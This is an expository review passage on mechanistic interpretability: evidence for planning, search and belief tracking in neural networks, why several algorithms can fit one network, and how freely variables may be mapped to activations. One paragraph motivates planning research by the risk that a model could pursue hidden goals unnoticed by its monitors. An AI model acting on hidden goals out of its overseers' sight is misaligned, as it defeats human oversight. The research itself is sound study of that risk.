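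Pre-caching is planning only in a weak sense. A network that kept a running total for later use would be pre-caching, even though it has no goal to guide what it outputs in the meantime.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets allow a more demanding test, because the second line must end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first. A network could write the second line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it.

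In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, writes rhyming verse. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable concept. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line, although the researchers had expected it to improvise.

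When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. The same features also raised the probability of the word "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit. In a sample of 25 other poems, injecting a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the line end in that word 70% of the time. They found such features in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method misses some features.

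Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this kind of evidence into a general definition. Suppose the network is about to output token $y_n$ and will later output $y_m$. It is planning for $y_m$ if a feature active at an earlier position meets two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding:** $y_m$ is among the tokens that the feature most directly promotes.
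- **Precursor influence:** subtracting the feature at that position changes $y_n$, changes at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$, and removes $y_m$ from the output.

If the feature promotes $y_m$ but has an effect only immediately before $y_m$ appears, they label the case "improvisation". They label it "can't say" when $y_m$ already appears in the prompt or when the subtraction turns the output into nonsense.

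They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than Haiku. It continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both criteria. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last word. Of 60 short programming problems the model had solved, they classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. In one of the 13, the model had to sort pairs by their second element. A feature for the "1" that selects this element was active before the model wrote the comma needed before it. When they suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma.

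The first criterion may be too strict for poetry. A network could prepare for a rhyme by representing only its sound, not a specific word, and a feature for that sound might not promote any one word strongly enough to meet the criterion. Gemma-2-2B had features for sounds such as "et".

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore allows the goal to be a concept as well as a word. To count as planning, the representation of the goal must cause both the later word (forward planning) and a context that makes that word fit (backward planning). Backward planning is stricter than precursor influence, for which any change in the context is enough. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' injections, for example, a poem about a bot whose responses were never flawed continued with "who tried to be helpful and green". The line ends in the injected word, but little before it makes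 that word fit.

Hanna and Ameisen found both kinds of planning over very short distances. Asked to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", Alibaba's open model Qwen-3 14B outputs "an" because "accountant" comes next. In such cases, suppressing features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often output "a" by mistake, and multiplying the same features by five corrected many of these errors. The effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so most of the influence passes through intermediate steps rather than directly from the planned word's features to "an".

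In couplets, researchers swapped the rhyme features at the end of the first line. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with their normal rhyming rate of about 60%. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written under the swap, then had the models complete each line with the swap still in place. The models produced the new rhyme equally often in both cases, so the swap hadn't made the earlier words in the line better suited to that rhyme. These models mostly retrieve the rhyme from the first line when they near the end of the second.

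Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, concluded nearly the opposite, that planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 models, including Qwen-3 models, by adding a vector at the end of the first line to push the model towards a different rhyme. They also took second lines written without the vector, deleted the last word, and asked the model to complete them without seeing the first line. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. The lines therefore contain some hint of their rhyme, but part of it could come from the subject matter. For example, a first line about the night makes "light" a likely ending whether or not the network prepared for it.

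Changing the rhyme at the end of the first line is also weak evidence of planning by itself, since a network that looks up that line's last word only when it needs a rhyme would respond to the same change. To distinguish planning from late lookup, *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) swapped activations either at that word or at the line break after it. In the largest models of three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. Swapping those activations had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but in Gemma-3-27B it redirected the rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer. With only five pairs of prompts, the 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%, which is still far above the near-zero rates in the other two models.

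So the disagreement is mostly about what counts as planning. The table gives a result that would refute each claim and covers whether a network could satisfy that claim while choosing the rhyme only at the last word.

| Claim | A result that would refute it | Could a network that chooses the rhyme at the last word satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| The line break holds information about the rhyme | A probe does no better there than at later positions | Yes |
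| The network uses the information at the line break (Ma and Rui) | Swapping the activations there leaves the rhyme unchanged | Yes, if it retrieves the rhyme from there at the end |
| A feature for the word shapes the tokens before it (Nainani and colleagues) | Removing the feature early leaves those tokens unchanged | No |
| The representation causes both the rhyme and a line that suits it (Hanna and Ameisen) | The line written under a swap suits the new rhyme no better than the original line | No |
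| The rhyme responds to a push, and the line hints at it (Maar and colleagues) | Without the first line, the rhyme returns only at the chance rate | Only if the subject matter supplies the hint |

### Search in chess and Sokoban

"Search" usually means that a system generates several courses of action, works out where they lead and chooses between them, which is more than planning for one outcome. Search is easier to study in games because the possible actions and their consequences are known exactly.

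In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line. Activations on the squares of future moves also had unusually large effects on the move it chose. They called this look-ahead, which is a narrower claim than search, since a network could represent one good continuation without comparing it with any other. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that Leela considers several sequences of moves and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly with the position.

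Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that Leela solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated their analyses on puzzles that Leela gets wrong, to find out whether look-ahead fails there or works normally and is overridden. The paper argues for the second explanation. A wrong move therefore doesn't refute the claim that a network looks ahead.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, made a broader claim about an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. Some pushes can't be undone, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by trial and error and has no built-in simulator of the game. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

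They chose two variables for each of the 64 squares. One records the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other records the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square. Each variable takes one of five values: up, down, left, right or never. Together, the 128 values describe a route for the agent and for every box.

In each layer, the agent's network has 32 activations for every square. Probes that read only one square's 32 activations predicted both variables far better than probes given the board itself. Probes that also read the neighbouring squares did hardly any better, so the mapping from variables to activations is unusually local.

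To test whether the agent uses these values, they designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. If the agent uses the values, it should then solve the level by the long route. In the last layer, this happened in 98.8% of trials for the agent's own route and 80.6% for the route of a box. Adding random vectors of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials. The weakest result was for boxes in the first layer, at 56.2% against 31.5% with random vectors.

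This is strong evidence that the agent forms routes and acts on them, but there is less evidence that it evaluates them. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the decoded route first runs into an obstacle and then changes, or grows from a box and from a target at the same time. They describe the process as resembling a parallel search from both ends. They also made the agent wait for five moves before acting, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, and the decoded routes became more accurate. A lack of improvement would have counted against search, but we would also expect improvement from a process that extends a single route step by step without ever comparing it with another.

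The formal model is incomplete because its 128 variables describe the contents of a plan but not the rule that computes each version from the last. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) looks for this rule in a similar network. The network failed on a 40-by-40 board because its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. Adjusting the weights so that the plan's activations travelled farther let the network solve the level. Explaining a failure and suggesting a repair that works is a harder test of a proposed mechanism than matching examples by eye.

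### Tracking what a character believes

"The model believes that the cup contains coffee" and "the model represents Carla as believing that the cup contains coffee" are different claims. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied the second kind in Llama-3-70B-Instruct in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. If neither can see the other, the right answer to "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" is "coffee", and the right answer to the same question about the bottle is "unknown".

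Their high-level model answers the question about the cup in four steps:

1. It labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
2. With each drink it stores the labels of the character and container that belong to it, along with the drink's own label.
3. When the question names Carla and the cup, it finds the drink stored with their labels and retrieves that drink's label, "second".
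4. It uses "second" to find the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks, because in each one the network uses a copied label to find information at an earlier position. The model can be tested with a source story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so that the answer is "tea" and the drink's label is "first". If we copy only this label into the run on the original story, then under the model the answer should become "beer", the first drink in that story, even though "beer" is not the right answer to either question. A network that carried the drink's name directly to the end would answer "coffee" or "tea".

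They ran this test on 80 pairs of stories, replacing the activations at the last position one layer at a time. Between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer". After layer 56, it changed to "tea" in all 80 cases, because the network had already retrieved the word by then. The swap therefore transfers a label in the earlier layers and a drink in the later ones, as the order of the steps requires. In other tests, they found the stored labels at the positions of the drink words, in layers 33 to 38.

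These steps aren't specific to belief. They would also work for "What did Carla put in the cup?" The second half of the study, in which the story includes a sentence stating that one character can see the other, is closer to the ordinary meaning of "believe". The high-level model adds a label for who can see whom, which the network copies both to the sentence about visibility and to the later question. Replacing the activations of the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink that the character would have seen, but only up to layer 23. Replacing those of the question and answer worked only after layer 31. Between these layers, neither replacement worked alone but both together did, as expected if the network has to match two copies of the label. Because the stories had only two characters, Prakash and colleagues could not establish exactly what information the match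 retrieves. They also tested only stories for which the network answered correctly.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four requirements for claiming that a network itself believes something. The network's internal representation of the belief should be accurate where we expect the network to know the truth, be coherent, work uniformly across subjects, and guide the network's behaviour. We can test the last requirement by intervening on the representation, and the others by comparing it across many statements. If the representation switched between true and false when a statement was reworded, it would fail the coherence requirement, however well a probe could read it.

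### Whether the criterion still matches the word

Someone could accept all of these measurements and still deny that they concern planning or belief. For example, writing a comma because a "1" will follow meets Nainani and colleagues' criteria for planning, but it looks more like completing a familiar phrase. Hanna and Ameisen consider a similar objection, that "an accountant" might work as one long word. They answer that the models also choose "is" over "are" to suit a number they have yet to output, and that the long-word explanation is much less plausible in that case.

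A definition can also exclude too much. Researchers who study game-playing agents had usually defined planning as the use of an explicit model of the world, so an agent without one could not plan, whatever happened inside it. Bush and colleagues dropped this requirement and asked only that the agent predict consequences in some way. Their conclusion that the agent plans depends on this definition as well as on their experiments.

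The usual reply is that an experiment tests whether a model meets the criterion, whatever the word means. People who disagree about the meaning of "plan" can still agree on whether Ma and Rui's swaps at the line break redirect the rhyme. The choice of criterion isn't arbitrary either, because clear cases constrain it. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Nobody would say that producing this sequence requires planning, which is a good reason to reject any criterion that a successful probe alone can satisfy.

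The reply works as long as nobody draws further conclusions from the word. Hanna and Ameisen study planning partly because a model that can plan without writing its plans down might pursue hidden goals unnoticed by its monitors. Choosing "an" to suit "accountant" is planning by their definition, but it is very weak evidence about that danger. Testing for hidden goals would need a separate criterion, one that covers planning further ahead and toward goals that the prompt doesn't supply.

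Part of the ordinary meaning of "belief" may not describe a mechanism. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that carrying information is not enough for belief, because a belief is also held to a standard of truth, so a false belief is defective. Prakash and colleagues' swaps show which activations produce the answer "beer", but no such swap could show that the network's own states are subject to this standard.

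## When several algorithms fit the same network

Suppose a network takes three true-or-false inputs, A, B and C. One researcher thinks it computes "(A and B) or C", and another thinks it computes "(A or C) and (B or C)". The two formulas agree on all eight possible inputs, so the researchers cannot decide between them from inputs and outputs alone.

The two algorithms still describe different high-level models. The first has one intermediate variable, X = (A and B), while the second has two, P = (A or C) and Q = (B or C). Suppose all three inputs are true in the base run and false in the source run. Copying the value of X from the source run into the base run should leave the answer "true", because C is still true. Copying the value of P instead should change the answer to "false", because the last step needs both P and Q to be true.

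Philosophers call it underdetermination when incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that this problem occurs throughout interpretability and that no amount of data removes it without further assumptions. How many explanations can be ruled out by interventions is an empirical question.

### Anderson's argument about behaviour

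In 1978, psychologists were arguing over whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as descriptions. The psychologist John Anderson pointed out that a theory of representation predicts no behaviour until someone specifies the processes that operate on the representation, and that different processes can make up for a change in the representation.

In one theory, people store pictures and apply an operation $T$ to them, such as a rotation. Let $f$ be a reversible translation from pictures to descriptions. In a rival theory, people store descriptions and apply $f \circ T \circ f^{-1}$, which translates a description into a picture, applies $T$ and translates the result back. When one operation follows another, the translations between them cancel, so the rival theory predicts the same answer as the original after any number of steps. Response times help distinguish the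 theories only if we know independently how long each step should take.

Anderson allowed that physiological evidence might settle the matter. Interpretability researchers have the equivalent, with full access to every activation.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues tested the limits of this access on networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. Their main example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

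They first listed every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output, ran each by itself, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a series of logic gates. A unit might have an activation of 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.9 when one is true and 1.7 when both are. If we count everything above 0.5 as "true", the unit computes "or". If we count only activations above 1.3, it computes "and". The search followed every such reading through the later layers and dropped those that became inconsistent. This left an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. That is an undercount, because the search assigned each gate to a single unit and ignored gates spread over several.

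The search in the other direction began with algorithms. There are 56 formulas for XOR that use "and", "or" and "not" and are shallow enough for the network. For this example, Méloux and colleagues tested only two of them, against every group of units and every way of dividing the activations into "true" and "false". Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1. Together they had 159 perfect minimal mappings, where "minimal" means that nested versions of one mapping aren't counted separately.

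Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so these totals don't mean that the network runs 45,000 algorithms. Some differences in location may be harmless, since a network can hold the same value in two places. The more serious result is that two different algorithms both got perfect scores on a test designed to tell algorithms apart.

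The problem was worse in larger networks. With two units in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 explanations in the search that began with circuits and 8 in the search that began with algorithms. With five units, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanations. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

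Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three units per layer to compute between one and six logic gates at once from the same two inputs. The number of explanations for each gate fell as they added gates, up to four, and then showed no clear change. They had expected a decrease because computing more gates leaves fewer spare units. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the number of interpretations.

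It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. XOR has only four distinct inputs, so ignoring the noise there are just 16 pairs of base and source, and many wrong hypotheses can pass all of these tests. A language model has many more inputs on which a wrong hypothesis could fail, but it also has many more places where a spurious match could occur.

Méloux and colleagues also tested somewhat more realistic data, using a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

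*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studied pretrained language models and tested every subset of the small groups of neurons that researchers would report as responsible for an answer. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. Whether a group is unique may therefore depend on the behaviour under study as well as the size of the network.

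### Whether different circuits are interchangeable

If many circuits reproduce a behaviour, they might be competing explanations or partial descriptions of one mechanism. Two studies from 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Given a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, the model should output D. They divided words into four bands by their frequency in the training data, added a mixed condition, and extracted three circuits for each condition in each model, 75 in all. To extract a circuit, they removed connections one at a time as long as the output barely changed.

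Circuits from different word-frequency bands shared only 37% to 76% of their combined connections, depending on the model. This does not establish that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. When Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections found only for one band and added them to a core common to all conditions, the accuracy gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on that band. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. Most of the attention heads already known to carry out copying belonged to the common core.

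They also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In the six networks where separate tests had confirmed that these two rules used different components, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method for finding circuits in GPT-2 small on a single task, completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Combining published options for scoring connections, disabling them, choosing prompts and measuring success gave 15,840 settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

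Mahale then compared which examples each circuit answered correctly. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Two circuits could therefore be equally accurate while agreeing on which sentences they got right barely more often than chance would predict. Mahale presents this as a direct reply to Bayat Makou and colleagues, arguing that circuits representing one mechanism should be interchangeable and that these are not.

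| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What varied | The words in the prompts | The settings of the method |
| Circuits | 75 | 7,561 |
| Overlap in connections | 37–76% on average between bands | 4% for the median pair |
| Agreement on individual examples | 78–93% in the four larger models | 60% |
| Correction for chance | None | Kappa of 0.015 |

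The results conflict less than they seem to. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits were correct about half the time. Circuits that barely perform a task are poor candidates for explaining it, so their disagreement is weak evidence about rival explanations of success. However, kappa stayed below 0.05 even among the largest circuits, which were correct about 95% of the time.

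The agreement between circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues report is also weaker evidence than it looks. In their four larger models, the circuits' average accuracy on their own band ranged from 88% to 96%. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time, with unrelated errors, will agree on $0.88^2 + 0.12^2$, or 79%, of examples. At 96% accuracy, they will agree on 92%. The reported agreement of 78% to 93% is about what unrelated errors would produce, so it doesn't show that the circuits fail on the same examples. The case for a single mechanism therefore depends on the transfer between bands and the shared core.

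The two studies therefore support different claims about whether circuits are interchangeable. Circuits found with one method can work equally well on new kinds of input, while circuits found with different methods can have similar accuracy but make unrelated mistakes. Some of those mistakes may come from cutting out most of the network, in which case they are weak evidence about how the intact network works. In either case, different circuit diagrams are not enough to show that the algorithms differ.

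Mahale's results are more worrying for anyone who has to act on an explanation. The most common description of the circuits (41%) placed many components mainly in the early layers. The next most common (28%) placed a few components mainly in the late layers. Much of this contrast comes from circuit size, but the layers named still differed in 27% of pairs of equal-sized circuits.

### Two accounts of how networks combine permutations

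A dispute over which algorithm one small network uses shows how rival algorithms arise in practice and what it took to make progress in deciding between them. The network, which has one hidden layer, receives two permutations, $x$ and $y$, and must output their combination, $xy$. Each permutation is a way to shuffle five cards among five places, and there are 120 such shuffles. Doing shuffle $y$ and then shuffle $x$ has the same effect as the single shuffle $xy$.

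Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix $\rho(x)$ to every shuffle $x$ so that $\rho(x)\rho(y) = \rho(xy)$; such an assignment is called a representation. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(xy)$.
3. Give each candidate answer $z$ a score equal to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(xy)\rho(z^{-1})$, where $z^{-1}$ is the shuffle that undoes $z$.

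The trace is largest when $z = xy$, because the product is then the identity matrix. The same scheme covers an algorithm other researchers had found for modular addition.

The evidence looked strong. The input weights consisted almost entirely of entries from two representations, and the entries of $\rho(xy)$ could be recovered from the hidden layer. The $\rho(xy)$ entries accounted for only 11% of the variation in the main group of hidden units, but removing them raised the network's error from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Removing the parts that depended on $x$ or $y$ alone made no difference.

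Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case in which the matrices are single numbers. They noticed instead that the input to almost every hidden unit took only a few values. Each value corresponded to a coset, which in the simplest case is the set of all shuffles that move a card from one given place to another.

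In one example, a unit helps determine whether the combined shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place 1. Let $i$ be the place to which $y$ moves that card, and let $j$ be the place from which $x$ moves a card to place 1. The unit receives $2(i - j)$. If $y$ moves the card from place 5 to place 3, and $x$ moves the card in place 3 to place 1, the input is 0 and the combined shuffle does move the card from 5 to 1. If $x$ instead fills place 1 from place 4, the input is −2. ReLU also turns this into 0, so a second unit with the opposite sign is needed to detect the mismatch. When either unit is above zero, the network can rule out every answer that moves the card from 5 to 1. Twenty-five such pairs of places are enough to identify any shuffle by elimination.

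Stander and colleagues tested this with interventions on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of the contribution from $x$ alone should stop the two contributions from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0%. Reversing both signs should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because one unit could then replace two, and the error fell further. They argued that the matrix algorithm doesn't predict this last result. They also showed that counting shared cosets would produce the correlations that Chughtai and colleagues had taken as evidence of matrix multiplication.

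### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier descriptions of the individual units were correct. Each unit's weights come from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues said, and take one value per coset, as Stander and colleagues said. But neither team had explained how the units work together.

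For one common representation, the formula that Wu and colleagues give reduces to a simple rule. Let $v_1, \dots, v_5$ be five different numbers, one for each place, which the network's weights determine. Apart from scale and a term that is the same for every candidate, the score of candidate $z$ is

$$-\sum_{q=1}^{5} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{x^{-1}(z(q))} - v_{y(q)}\big)$$

where $y(q)$ is the place to which $y$ moves the card in place $q$. If $z$ is the right answer, then doing $z$ and undoing $x$ leaves every card where $y$ put it. All five differences are 0, and so is the score. If $z$ is wrong, the differences contain the same five numbers in mismatched order. They still add up to 0, but they aren't all 0, so at least one is positive and the score falls below 0. The unit in the earlier example computes one of these differences, with $v_p = 6 - 2p$.

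To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. The program works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates by how much the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised network.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can depart from the idealised ones.
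4. It counts the inputs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the limit in step 3. The real network must get all of these right.

The guarantee is valid even when the explanation is wrong, but a poor explanation makes the limit in step 3 large, so the program may guarantee little or nothing. The program must also be faster than running all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, which would give the exact accuracy. Under Wu and colleagues' explanation, the idealised network treats all pairs alike, so a single run is enough for step 2. Their program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair.

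They applied it to 100 trained networks with essentially perfect accuracy. The coset explanation guaranteed an accuracy of 0% for every network. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them and nothing for about half. When they inspected the failures, they found that many of these networks departed from the explanation, for instance because they lacked some of the units that the formula requires.

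A proof is a stricter test than an intervention. Stander and colleagues predicted whether accuracy would rise, fall or stay the same, and several explanations can lead to the same prediction. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. A proof also covers every input rather than a sample, and it requires exact values. The coset explanation didn't specify which numbers the units assign to the cosets, and it omitted the bias, a constant added to each output score. These gaps don't count against an explanation in an intervention test, but a proof has to use the worst case for anything left unspecified.

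Failure to find a proof is weaker evidence, because someone has to translate the informal explanation into a program, and Wu and colleagues concede that their assumptions for the coset version may have been too pessimistic. The 0% doesn't mean that the coset account is false, since Wu and colleagues' own explanation implies that the units behave as Stander and colleagues observed. A tight guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is the only correct one, because it concerns the network's accuracy, and another explanation might guarantee the same accuracy. Nobody has shown that the method works on anything close to a large language model.

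### Inputs that always vary together

Even a complete set of interventions can fail to reveal some mistakes if the inputs are too limited. Suppose each prompt states the same yes-or-no fact twice, and the two statements agree in every prompt tested. The network copies the first statement to an intermediate unit and from there to the output. It also stores the second statement but never uses it.

A researcher proposes a high-level model in which the fact determines an intermediate variable, which determines the answer. This causal chain is right, but the researcher maps the fact to the second statement and the intermediate variable to the unit that the first statement feeds. The researcher's tests all succeed. Setting the intermediate unit to "yes" or "no" changes the output as predicted, and on ordinary runs the second statement always matches the answer. But the mapping identifies the wrong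 cause, so if the first statement is "yes" and the second is "no", the high-level model predicts "no" while the network outputs "yes".

Restricting the explanation to prompts in which the two statements agree would make its predictions correct, but the explanation would still name the wrong input as the cause. Researchers can easily test for this error by writing a prompt in which the statements conflict. In ordinary text, though, many properties occur together and are hard to separate, and a researcher may not know which to vary. No finite set of inputs removes the problem entirely, because the network could behave differently on an input outside the set.

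### Usefulness, simplicity and further tests

Some researchers reply that an explanation need not be unique as long as it is useful. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* connects this view to constructive empiricism, the position in the philosophy of science that a good theory predicts what we can observe but need not describe hidden mechanisms as they really are. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but predict the same results.

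The comparison holds only if the rival explanations predict the same results wherever anyone will use them. The copying circuits nearly meet this condition, since a circuit extracted from common words usually works on rare ones too. Mahale's circuits don't meet it, because two that look equally good overall can predict different results for a particular sentence, and an engineer relying on them could end up looking at opposite ends of the network. Two explanations of the repeated fact are equally useful until the statements in a prompt conflict. Usefulness settles the matter for a stated purpose and range of inputs, but people often want explanations to predict what happens outside that range.

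Another way to break ties is to prefer the simplest algorithm. This would favour "(A and B) or C", which needs two operations, over its rival, which needs three, but a trained network need not use the shorter formula. In the XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation remained even when they preferred the smallest circuits, and they doubted that one extra unit was a good reason to reject a different explanation.

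The permutation networks offer a more direct test of whether networks tend to learn simple solutions. Chughtai and colleagues expected them to learn representations with small matrices more often, but the networks learned one representation with 4-by-4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues' explanation accounts for this difference, because a complete circuit needs at least 25 units for the first representation and 100 for the second. The number of units also correctly ranks the other representations by how often the networks learn them, while matrix size does not. Preferring simpler algorithms can therefore help, provided that simplicity is measured by what the network needs to implement them rather than by how easy they are to write down.

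The most promising response is to look for further tests. For example, in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first specifying what it is. They create variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other network. The resulting score is near 1 when the activations can't distinguish the two networks and near 0 when they can.

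Sun and Toneva tried this on six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They wrote each in RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, and built 100 networks from each program, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, while pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, so the method separates similar algorithms less sharply. On the task of completing sentences with "Mary", GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other but 0.73 and 0.92 within their own families, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

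This test can separate algorithms that agree on nearly every answer. It doesn't identify the algorithm, although a researcher could in principle compare a trained network with networks built from each rival program. The test also requires knowing which components are irrelevant to the task, and Mahale's results suggest that this may depend heavily on the settings of the method used to find them.

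## How freely variables may be mapped onto activations

Researchers can test a high-level model only together with a mapping. If they may choose any mapping, a false hypothesis can pass, because the mapping can supply whatever the network lacks. Philosophers of mind debated a version of this problem long before language models existed.

### Putnam's argument and Chalmers's reply

On an early account, a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the two change in step. In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that almost any physical system passes this test for almost any computation. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, for four seconds. A rock warming in the sun changes slightly every second, so over the same time it passes through four physical states, p1, p2, p3 and p4. If p1 and p3 are mapped to A,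 and p2 and p4 to B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the program does.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the rock lacks the right causal structure. A program specifies what would happen from other states and on other inputs, while Putnam's mapping covers only the states the rock passed through. Chalmers also divided the state of a computation into parts and required each part to correspond to a separate part of the physical system, with the same causal relations between the parts.

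Causal abstraction has much the same requirements. It gives each variable its own place in the network and tests what would happen if the variable's value were different. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues present it as a more exact account of the causal structure Chalmers had in mind. They also accept that a 2025 theorem brings back Putnam's problem in a stronger form.

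### A theorem that fits any algorithm to any network

DAS maps variables onto rotated coordinates of a layer's activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rotation with any reversible function that turns the activations into the same number of new coordinates. Each variable maps to some of these coordinates. As in DAS, a swap replaces a variable's coordinates with those from the source input, then converts the result back into activations.

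They prove that, for any algorithm that solves a task, some mapping of this kind makes every interchange intervention come out as the algorithm predicts. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input (input-injectivity).
- For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of that layer's activations makes the network give that answer (output-surjectivity).
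- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These are mild assumptions for a language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if rounding is ignored, a transformer with random weights is input-injective with probability 1. Output-surjectivity can fail in principle, because a network with a very large vocabulary may have words that can never be its top prediction. In practice, nearly every word seems to be reachable.

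The proof builds the mapping one layer at a time. Different inputs produce different activations, and one real number is enough to identify any one of countably many inputs. The mapping uses this to turn the activations into coordinates that each identify the whole input. To read a variable's value from its coordinate, we look up the input and run the algorithm on it.

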